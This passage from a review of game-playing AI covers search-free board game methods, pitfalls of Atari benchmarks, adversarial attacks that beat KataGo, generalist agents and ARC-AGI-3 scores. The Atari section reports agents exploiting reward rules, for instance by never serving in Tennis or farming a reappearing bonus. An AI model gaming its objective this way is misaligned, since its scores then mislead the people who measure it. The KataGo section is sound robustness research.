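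No one has shown that DreamerV3 can match AlphaZero in chess or Go. It chooses moves without looking ahead during play, which has been a serious handicap for programs in those games.

### Board games without search in training

Two systems from 2026 have narrowed the gap between model-free methods and AlphaZero in board games by learning without any search.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero with a form of Q-learning close to DQN's. One network estimates the value of every move, and the policy gives higher probabilities to moves with higher estimates. The main change is that the program subtracts the value of the next position instead of adding it, because the opponent moves next. If the next position is worth 3 to the opponent, the move that led there has a target of −3. The full formula also includes a small term that keeps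 the policy varied. The replay store holds 150 million records, compared with DQN's one million.

The first targets in Q-learning are guesses from a random network, and in all three early attempts the network ended up giving every move the same value. Three later attempts began with an "ignition" stage, which uses the final result of each game as the target before switching to Q-learning, and all three succeeded.

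QZero trained for five months on seven ordinary graphics processors. Liu and Wang describe its strength as comparable to AlphaGo's, but they mean AlphaGo's network playing without search:

| Go player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| QZero, no search | 2,000–2,100 (estimate) |
| AlphaGo, no search | about 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero, no search | 3,055 |
| Top human professionals | about 3,600–3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

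The estimate for QZero comes from its rank of 5 dan on an online platform, where it played against people and never played AlphaGo. At this level it would have almost no chance against a leading professional. It was still improving when training ended, and unlike AlphaGo it used no human games. The experiment shows that Q-learning can produce a good amateur Go player with little hardware, which many researchers had doubted. It doesn't show that search is unnecessary for the highest level of play. Liu and Wang also adjusted the settings often during the first two months and tested only Go, so they haven't yet shown that the method is general.

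Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Board Games*, tested a wider range of games. Their method, KLENT, has a network that outputs both a policy π and an action value Q for every move. Where AlphaZero would run a search to improve the policy, KLENT uses a formula:

new probability of a ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β·log π(a)) / (α + β) )

The constant β, set to 0.1, keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α, set to 0.03, keeps it varied. Suppose there are two moves, and the network gives the better one a probability of 0.1 but estimates its value as 0.2 higher. The formula raises its probability to 0.46. If the estimates stay the same, further updates will raise it more, but one mistaken estimate can't change the policy completely. KLENT trains its values on targets that blend the game's final result with the network's own estimates along the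 way.

KLENT was compared with AlphaZero, two more efficient versions of AlphaZero, DQN and another model-free method on five games: Othello, Hex, 9 × 9 Go, and small versions of chess and shogi. The comparison counted the positions the simulator calculated during training, including those inside searches. KLENT needed 75 million to win half its games, on average, against a fixed set of opponents. The next best method, Gumbel AlphaZero, needed 300 million. KLENT's advantage was largest in 9 × 9 Go, Hex and Othello. In the small versions of chess and shogi, which have fewer than ten legal moves on average, it was about level with the search methods.

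KLENT's network also played well with search added after training. When every program used 800 simulations per move, KLENT won 77% of its games against the same opponents, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. All training stopped after 800 million simulator positions, a small number by DeepMind's standards. Ota and colleagues caution that search may still do better when thousands of processors are available. On a full-sized Go board, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero.

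Athénan also makes training more efficient, but it does so by learning from more of the positions its search examines. AlphaZero trains only on positions from its games, while *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) trains Athénan on the other searched positions too. Athénan's search is a form of minimax, which assumes best play by both sides, and it follows the most promising line to the end of the game. Its rewards can reflect the speed of a win or the final score. Athénan consistently beat ExIt, a self-play method that learns from search as AlphaZero does, and surpassed the best earlier results in Hex, Othello and Arimaa. Cohen-Solal also matched the best results in Morpion Solitaire, a pencil-and-paper puzzle for one player.

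All the methods in the table below train a new network for each game or task, so only the algorithms are general. Methods that train in a simulator (a program that runs the game) still depend on someone having programmed the rules.

| Method | Games covered | Need for rules | Use of search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MuZero | Go, backgammon, 2048 | Learns its own model | Training and play | Random events make the tree much wider |
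| EfficientZero and V2 | Atari; V2 adds robot control | Learn their own model | Training and play | Heavy computation for each step of play |
| Student of Games | Chess, Go, poker, Scotland Yard | Yes | Training and play | Weaker than AlphaZero; must list every possible hand |
| Ataraxos | Stratego, Hanabi, dou dizhu | Simulator | Play only | No reported results in chess or Go |
| DreamerV3 | Atari, Minecraft, mazes, robot control | Learns its own model | None | No look-ahead during play |
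| QZero | Go | Simulator | None | Amateur strength; one game |
| KLENT | Five smaller board games, full-sized Go | Simulator | None in training; optional in play | Untested with very large computing budgets |
| Athénan | Hex, Othello, Arimaa, Morpion Solitaire | Yes | Training and play | Needs exact rules and no hidden information |

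## What do the scores measure, and where do the systems fail?

Researchers usually summarise a system's results on dozens of games in one or two percentages. These percentages depend on how the researchers average the scores, which human they use as the reference, how long a test game may last, and which training run they report. Even a fair average is a poor guide to a system's worst results. Some Go programs that are far stronger than any professional lose most of their games against an opponent trained to find their weaknesses.

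### One number for 57 games

Suppose an agent has human-normalised scores of 50%, 80%, 120%, 300% and 5,000% on five games. Its median is 120% and its mean is 1,110%. Doubling the best score would raise the mean to 2,110% without changing the median. If the two lowest scores fell to 0%, the median would still be 120% and the mean would fall only to 1,084%. Neither figure shows that the agent is below the human reference in two of the five games. Capping each score at 100% gives an average of 86%, which shows that the agent is below the reference in some games, but counts 5,000% the same as 120%.

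The choice of average can change which agent looks best. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, gives the example of Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising situations and explores from there. It had a higher mean score than Agent57 but did poorly in several games, including Breakout and Boxing. The median can also mislead, because researchers can raise it by adjusting an agent's settings to suit the few games near the middle. Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median.

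A game point also adds more percentage points in some games than in others. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' results for Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play scores −18.55 and the human reference scores −16.40. This gap is so small that each extra point adds 47 percentage points, and MuZero's score of 23.94 becomes 1,976%. In Pong, a perfect score of 21 comes to only 118%.

MuZero scored 153% in Tennis, probably without playing a point. It averaged 0 over 1,000 test games, with a standard deviation of 0, while the human reference score was −8.27. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) explains that random play in Tennis loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing, for example by never serving.

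### How good is the reference human?

The human reference for DQN was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Other studies used different human scores. In Seaquest, for example, the human score was 28,010 in the 2013 DQN tests and 42,055 in MuZero's results, so an agent that matched the first would reach about 67% of the second.

The human reference score can change within a study. MuZero averaged 243,401 points in Ms. Pac-Man from the usual start and 230,650 when games began from positions in human play. The human reference was 6,952 in the first test and 15,375 in the second. MuZero's percentage therefore fell from 3,659% to 1,518%, although its own score fell by only about 5%.

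Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 Atari games to find out how far these references lie below the best human play. On the usual scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that each game's record counted as 100%. Rainbow's median fell from 223% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

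World records are a harsh standard because each is the best game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is an average over many games. Many records also took several hours of play, whereas agents usually have to stop after 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter conditions, it beat one record with the time limit and three without it. Its median score rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% when the limit was removed, so time was not the main problem in most games.

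The time limit can also favour the agent. In easy games such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, and its score in 30 minutes is about six times its score in five. DQN's human tester played rounds of at most five minutes, so comparing the tester's score with an agent's 30-minute score exaggerates the agent's skill.

Some failures are strategies that agents learn. DQN and Rainbow clip every gain to +1, so in Bowling a strike earns them no more than a single pin. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. MuZero doesn't clip rewards, and it averaged 260 out of a possible 300. In Bank Heist, an agent learned that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and kept collecting it until time ran out.

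Fan counted at least 35 of 57 records that no leading agent had beaten by 2021. Agent57's mean on the record scale was still 126%, because a few very high scores outweighed the rest. Later agents have broken more records. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that broke 24. It learns three policies and uses a bandit method, as Agent57 does, to decide how to mix them. Its mean on the usual scale was 10,078%, twice MuZero's, but its median, 1,934%, was below MuZero's 2,041%, even when the team used each game's best score during training, as Agent57's team had.

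### Ten years of practice

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, or 5.184 million frames a day. The table converts each agent's training into continuous play at normal speed.

| Player | Frames per game | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN's human tester | 432,000 | 2 hours |
| Rainbow, MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days |
| *Learnable Behavior Control* agent | 1 billion | 193 days |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years |
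| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 19.8 years |
| Agent57 | up to 100 billion | 53 years |

MuZero had about 46,000 times as much practice at each game as the human tester. As Fan points out, nobody could have set an Atari record after 53 years of practice, because the games have not existed that long. Methods such as EfficientZero need far less play, but they score much lower than MuZero.

These figures measure the amount of experience, not how long training takes. MuZero's training took 12 hours per game because many copies played at once. This may be good enough for a video game, but collecting ten years of experience could take ten years for a robot, or for any task without a fast simulator.

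The comparison also leaves out what people know before they start. The tester's two hours came after a lifetime of learning about objects, ladders and fuel, while the agent started with random parameters. A person who has never played River Raid can guess that a fuel container is worth collecting. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, agents learn to shoot the containers, which earns points immediately, and soon run out of fuel.

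### Would a second training run give the same score?

Chance affects training, for example through the initial parameters and the actions the agent tries. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this effect by training MuZero ten times on each of five games.

| Game | Score in the main results | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 864 | 747 | 230 |
| Gravitar | 6,683 | 10,339 | 4,790 |
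| Ms. Pac-Man | 243,401 | 210,060 | 15,521 |
| Q*bert | 72,276 | 237,394 | 193,266 |
| Seaquest | 999,977 | 806,234 | 330,129 |

Across ten runs, the standard deviation is about 7% of the mean in Ms. Pac-Man but 81% in Q*bert. Q*bert's human-normalised score is 543% in the main results, but would be 1,785% if it were based on the average of the ten runs. The main results list the Q*bert score as 72,276 with a standard error of 27 points. That error covers only the uncertainty from testing one trained network over 1,000 games, so another network trained the same way could score very differently.

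A summary of many games varies less between runs than a single game's score, because good luck in one game can offset bad luck in another. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, five times each on 14 games. On the record scale, the median varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. That is still large compared with the improvement they were measuring, since with no time limit Rainbow-IQN's median over the full set of games was 3.13%, against 2.83% for Rainbow. Most of the full comparison used one run per game, because testing one agent on every game takes about a year on a single graphics processor.

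### Sticky actions and unfamiliar starts

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of joystick movements and ignoring the screen. The 2017 revision of the benchmark introduced *sticky actions* to prevent this. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. A memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, would run unchanged only about three times in a thousand (0.75²⁰).

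Toromanoff and colleagues report that sticky actions greatly reduced the scores of a method that relied on repetition but did not hurt DQN. In their stricter test of Rainbow, they used sticky actions, let training games continue after the agent lost its first life, and made the agent choose from all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. Rainbow's median on the record scale fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop almost as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow. A change in the test conditions could therefore hide several years of progress.

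MuZero's main Atari results come from the deterministic version of the games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested sticky actions separately, with five training runs in each setting, but only on Ms. Pac-Man. This test can't rule out memorisation in the other 56 games.

However, MuZero also played all 57 games from the human starting positions, which a memorised opening would not fit. It coped well in most of them. In River Raid, for example, its score fell only from 323,417 to 315,353. Its median percentage over all the games rose from 2,041% to 2,282%, partly because the human reference scores from these positions were often lower. Rainbow's median had fallen by almost a third in a similar test. But MuZero's average score dropped from 100 to 57 in Boxing, and by almost half in Gravitar and Q*bert.

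Starting from a different position is a mild change, because the rules, graphics and controls stay the same. Changing the game itself may hurt performance more. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes an argument by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues that trained systems are exceptionally good at one specific task, and that even small variations in a game's design can make them fail. The MuZero results support the weaker claim that a high score from the usual start does not guarantee equally good play from other positions in the same game.

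### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Unlike an Atari game, a Go opponent can adapt to exploit a player's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Much like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search.

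The attacking program, or *adversary*, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. The adversary could run this network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

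The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left stones inside KataGo's territory, which cancelled the points for that territory, and KataGo passed without removing the stones. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

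They then trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the adversary builds a small group for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. KataGo's stones then form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, and the adversary captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%.

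This cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million simulations per move, which can take a powerful home computer over an hour. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

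The adversary is a poor Go player. Its strategy depends on an opponent that overlooks the danger to the ring, which people notice easily. KataGo beats champions, champions beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, but the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle. They would rank KataGo above the amateurs and the adversary below them, and so predict an easy win for KataGo over the adversary.

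People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Programs besides KataGo have the same weakness. Other players have used the attack against several of them, and Wang and colleagues report that a different team trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 simulations per move.

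### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One was a longer contest in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns, a method that could fail for large groups.

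The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
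| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that all three defences failed, but it can't be used to rank them because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time. These adversaries all used variations of the ring attack, which people found no harder to defend against than the original. Another adversary exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 network, which it could get to give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

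The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks alone probably don't cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents with its own strengths and blind spots. If those opponents can't attack a ring effectively, the program doesn't learn to defend one. This would explain why so many Go programs share the weakness, but nobody has yet shown that a different training method removes it at this level of play.

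The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. One new adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

Ratings and win rates measure average strength against the opponents a program normally meets. Worst-case strength depends on the best opponent that anyone could find. Researchers can calculate it exactly for a game as small as the bluffing example, but Go has far too many positions, so they train adversaries and measure how often those adversaries win. A successful adversary proves that the program has a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because the adversary may need more training. Although professionals used KataGo to study their own games, it had been public for about three years before anyone exploited the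 ring.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

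## Can one trained system play many games, or a game it has never seen?

One neural network can learn to play dozens of Atari games, although a network trained on a single game usually plays that game better. Playing a game the system has never seen is harder. During 2026, language models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores on one collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, but nobody has yet shown a system that learns ordinary commercial video games as quickly as people do.

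DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero needed a new network for every game, so none of them showed that one trained system can play many games or a game it has never seen. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that games can differ in what the actions mean and what counts as success, as well as in how the screen looks.

### Treating play as a sequence

In 2022 two systems played many games with one set of weights, using the method of language models. A language model reads a text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. A game can also be turned into a series of tokens that record what the screen showed, what the player did, what the screen showed next, and so on. A network that predicts the next action in such a series can play the game.

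*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these systems, DeepMind's Gato. Gato cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token. A button press becomes a whole number, and a continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, becomes one of 1,024 levels. The network has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling a robot arm, describing pictures and holding conversations. The training loss counted only actions and words, so Gato did not have to predict the next screen. It learned the games by imitating records of play from separate reinforcement learning agents that had already mastered them, rather than through its own trial and error.

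Imitation works only if the players in the records are good. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) built at Google, learned from records of DQN agents at every stage of training, including the early games in which they played almost at random. Its series therefore has a token for the return that followed each moment, along with the screen, the action and the reward. The network learns to predict the return from the screen, and the action from the screen and the return together. To get good play out of mixed records, the program shifts the predicted returns upwards before it asks for an action:

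new probability of return R ∝ P(R) · exp(10·R)

Returns here range from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives a poor return of 0.2 a probability of 90% and a good return of 0.6 a probability of 10%. The formula gives them weights of 0.9 × e² = 6.7 and 0.1 × e⁶ = 40, which raises the good return's probability to 86%. The program draws a return from the new probabilities and takes an action that usually led to it. A return to which the network gives almost no probability stays unlikely, so the program rarely aims for a score that nobody could reach from that position.

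The Multi-Game Decision Transformer played 41 Atari games with one set of 200 million parameters. Its average human-normalised score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 126%. Gato matched or passed the human reference in 23 of 51 Atari games. Lee and colleagues found that agents trained on one game each were still the strongest, ahead of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, and Gato played worse than the specialist agents that supplied its training data.

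### Why one game can spoil another

Training on each game adjusts the same parameters, and the adjustments can conflict. Suppose a training step on one game would raise a weight by 0.3, and a step on a second game would lower it by 0.2. Training on both raises the weight by 0.1, which improves play in the first game less than training on it alone would and worsens play in the second. If the second game's errors are ten times as large, perhaps because it awards more points, its step becomes −2.0 and the first game has little effect on the weight. A larger network can reduce the conflict by using different weights for different games.

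Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's design on Atari games alone. It passed the human reference in 44 games, compared with 23 for the full version of Gato, which had to divide its parameters and training between Atari and hundreds of other tasks. The comparison shows that training on such a broad mixture lowered Atari performance, but not that learning many Atari games together does.

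Training on some games can also make a new one easier for a network to learn. Lee and colleagues kept five games out of training, then gave the network a small amount of data from each. It learned them better than a network that started from random parameters. But Gato's training did not help it learn Boxing, which Reed and colleagues had kept out of its training data. Training on other games seems to help when the new game is similar enough to them, and Atari games can look very different from each other.

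### One agent at the keyboard

SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays commercial 3D games through keyboard and mouse controls, as people do. It works from the image on the screen and an instruction, such as to find a campfire, and has no access to the game's code. It is built on a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that DeepMind trained further on recordings of people playing. Gemini provides general knowledge and the ability to break an instruction into steps. SIMA 2 can also explain what it intends to do.

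DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had kept out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. In both, SIMA 2 completed more of the assigned tasks than its predecessor, SIMA 1. The tasks were instructions to carry out, many of them short, so these results do not show that SIMA 2 can finish an unfamiliar game. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 has a short memory and still has trouble with long tasks and precise control.

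NitroGen, another agent for many commercial games, learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. Magne and colleagues (2026) read the players' actions from on-screen displays of their controllers. When they trained NitroGen further on games it had not seen, it achieved a success rate up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than a network trained from scratch. This is good evidence that a network can carry some skill from one game to another, but NitroGen still needed training on each new game.

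### The case that new video games remain unsolved

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has long argued that this kind of transfer is the proper test of game-playing systems. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) proposed general video game playing as the ideal test for artificial general intelligence. Togelius considers chess and Go a poor guide to other games. In Mobile Dev Memo's *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*, he points out that both games have no hidden information, relatively few turns and relatively few choices per turn.

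In a 2026 paper, Togelius and his colleagues argue that no existing method can learn a new video game in about the time a skilled person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, which explains their argument, puts that time at perhaps tens of hours. Reinforcement learning needs far more play than that, and the resulting system can fail after small changes to a familiar game. Planning methods carry over to new games more easily, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text but few sequences of game states and actions. When they do well in a famous game, they usually rely on human-written, game-specific software to interpret the screen, keep notes and carry out actions.

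One paper proposes a test in which a system would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in roughly the time a person would take. Popular Science quotes the paper as calling this a challenge "that we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

Popular Science illustrates the gap with an agent that needed four million keyboard interactions, about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out entirely new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is weak because finishing a game is different from understanding its mechanics. A fourfold difference would also be small next to the years of practice behind the best Atari scores.

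The argument about language models had stronger support when the paper appeared. *Learning to Play* describes a General Video Game Playing competition, which took the older tradition of programs that read a game's rules and extended it to video games. Togelius and others later adapted the competition's games for language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) presents the resulting test, which has more than 100 games and gives the models each game's state as text. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius on the models he tried: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

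In another test, language models wrote new games, and other language models then played them against agents that had learned each game by reinforcement learning. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7.5% to 9% of their games, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1, won 31% to 36%. All of these models were old by autumn 2026, but the gap between the two groups already suggested that language models do not inherently fail at unfamiliar games.

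### A hundred games from the app stores

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, built something close to the test that Togelius and his colleagues proposed. They selected 100 popular games from Steam and the Apple App Store that a player could get into within a few minutes. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and human players then tried it and asked for corrections. Using these versions avoided copyright problems and made it less likely that the exact game was in a tested model's training data.

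The researchers compared seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 106 people. Each person and model got two minutes of play per game. The models were too slow to play in real time, so a *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game, paused the game every second. At each pause, it gave the model recent screenshots and the model's own notes, then collected actions for the next second in five short batches. The models took more than ten times as long as people to finish the two minutes.

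The best model's overall score, a geometric mean across the games, was 8.5% of the human median. Very low scores pull a geometric mean down sharply. Models scored below 1% of the human level on 30 to 40% of the games, and the researchers counted any such score as 1%. A model that scored 20% on two thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 7%, but an ordinary average of about 14%. Ying and colleagues summarise the results as less than 10% of the human average on most games, though their detailed results are slightly better. Models typically scored 10 to 30% on the games in which they made progress, and they beat the median person on a few easy games. The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out unexplained rules.

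Two minutes is much less than the tens of hours that Togelius and his colleagues would allow, and nobody returned to a game for a second attempt. AI GameStore therefore measures how well a player does when first encountering a game. The results give little evidence of how far a model could improve with practice.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 small puzzle games made for the benchmark. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that a static test cannot capture interactive intelligence.

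People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize scores each level a model completes by dividing the human reference number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. If the reference is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it gets (20/40)² = 25% for that level.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
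| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's context management | 99.9% |

In the spring, it was reasonable for the blogger ddxgz to treat the scores as a sign of how far models were from people, as in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Within months, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says the model translated puzzles into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections without being told to. ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan.

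The two September figures come from the same model on the same day, so the difference is due to the harness. For ARC-AGI-3, a harness describes each state of the game to the model, passes the chosen action back, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. This last job matters because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the other used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. One such technique is *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary so that the model can continue for longer without losing what it has learned.

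If a model discovers on the first level that a certain tile rotates a shape, and later loses that note, it has to repeat the experiment. Because ARC Prize squares the ratio, the extra actions lower the score sharply. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human reference would score only 63%. Better memory could therefore account for much of the gap between the two figures, although the scores alone don't show how much.

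It is debatable which figure deserves more weight. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and the higher one shows what the model can do with suitable memory. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that a harness designed for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed. General settings that any customer can use are acceptable if the company reports them and their cost, even though they make comparisons less equal. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that a custom harness built at Duke University raised Claude's score on a single game from 0.25% to 97.1%.

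### Which objections do the new scores answer?

Even GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% clearly refutes the claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen, at least for small puzzle games. The objection about game-specific software is also much weaker here, because OpenAI's context management is a general-purpose feature. The models also worked out rules during play, whereas AI GameStore had found this to be one of the main weaknesses of older models.

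The results do not meet the challenge of the 100 most popular games. ARC-AGI-3's games change only when the player acts, have simple graphics and take far less time than a commercial game, so a high score does not show that a model could steer a car through traffic or remember a character's request from twenty hours earlier. Developers have also known the format since March and could practise on the public games, although the official scores come from games they had not seen.

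Speed remains a separate problem. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models score much lower in fast three-dimensional games when play continues while they think. The paper also examines a possible solution, in which the model writes a program to play the game. The program reacts quickly without calling the model, which revises it between attempts. The model then has to diagnose each failure, since a missed jump could come from misreading the screen, a bad plan or poor timing.

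### Writing the rules as a program

In board and card games, a language model can instead write a program that contains the rules, and an ordinary search algorithm can use that program to choose moves. Language models write code well because they have learned from a great deal of it, and with this method they don't have to calculate long sequences of moves themselves.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) measured how well models calculate the result of a move from formal rules. Averaged over 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a completely correct next state in 95.6% of cases, and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B in 31.3%. Even the better figure is too low for a deep search. If errors at each step were independent, a line of ten moves would be entirely correct 64% of the time, and a line of twenty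 moves 41% of the time. A program that correctly implements the rules makes no such errors at any depth, and it runs much faster.

Lehrach and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, presented at ICLR 2026. They give a language model the rules in ordinary language and records of a few games. The model writes a program that lists the legal moves, calculates the next state and determines who has won. The computer checks the program against the records and returns any errors to the model to fix. Once the program passes, Monte Carlo tree search uses it to choose moves, just as AlphaZero's search uses rules that people programmed. For games with hidden cards, the model also writes a function that guesses cards consistent with what the player has seen.

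The researchers tested the combination on ten games, four of them newly invented so that the model could not have read about them. In nine games, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. No network had to train on the new games, so the method comes close to the older idea of a general player that needs only the rules. It doesn't need the rules written in a formal language, but it still uses example games.

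*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage of search in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a program that accurately predicts randomly played games can still play badly. The problem is rules that rarely apply. Suppose the program has an error in a rule that applies in one of every 10,000 positions from random play. A check of 1,000 such positions would miss the error about 90% of the time. But if the rule offers a way to win, a good opponent will aim for it, and the program may face it in every game.

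Smaller language models make more basic mistakes. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to write such programs, using reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. Some of its programs for Quadranto failed to record that no player was due to move after the game ended. Complicated games with hidden information remained especially difficult. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may be unable to add the reasoning these games need if the original model never produces it.

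### Letting language models design the search

Language models can also develop the search method. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to a tree search, ran the new versions on many games, and used the best as starting points for further changes. They divided each player into two parts. One is the general search method, which decides where to explore, how to pass values back up the tree and which move to play. The other contains knowledge of one game, such as an estimate of who is ahead.

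This division helps to show which part deserves the credit. A mediocre search can look good if it has an excellent estimate of each position. Li and colleagues therefore ran every new search with the same game knowledge as a standard search based on AlphaZero's selection rule, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

amplification = (new result − standard result) / (best possible result − standard result)

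If the standard search averages 0.2 on a scale where a guaranteed win is 1, and the new search averages 0.6, the amplification is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The same improvement of 0.4 would give a higher amplification in a game where the standard search averaged 0.5, because the largest possible improvement would be smaller.

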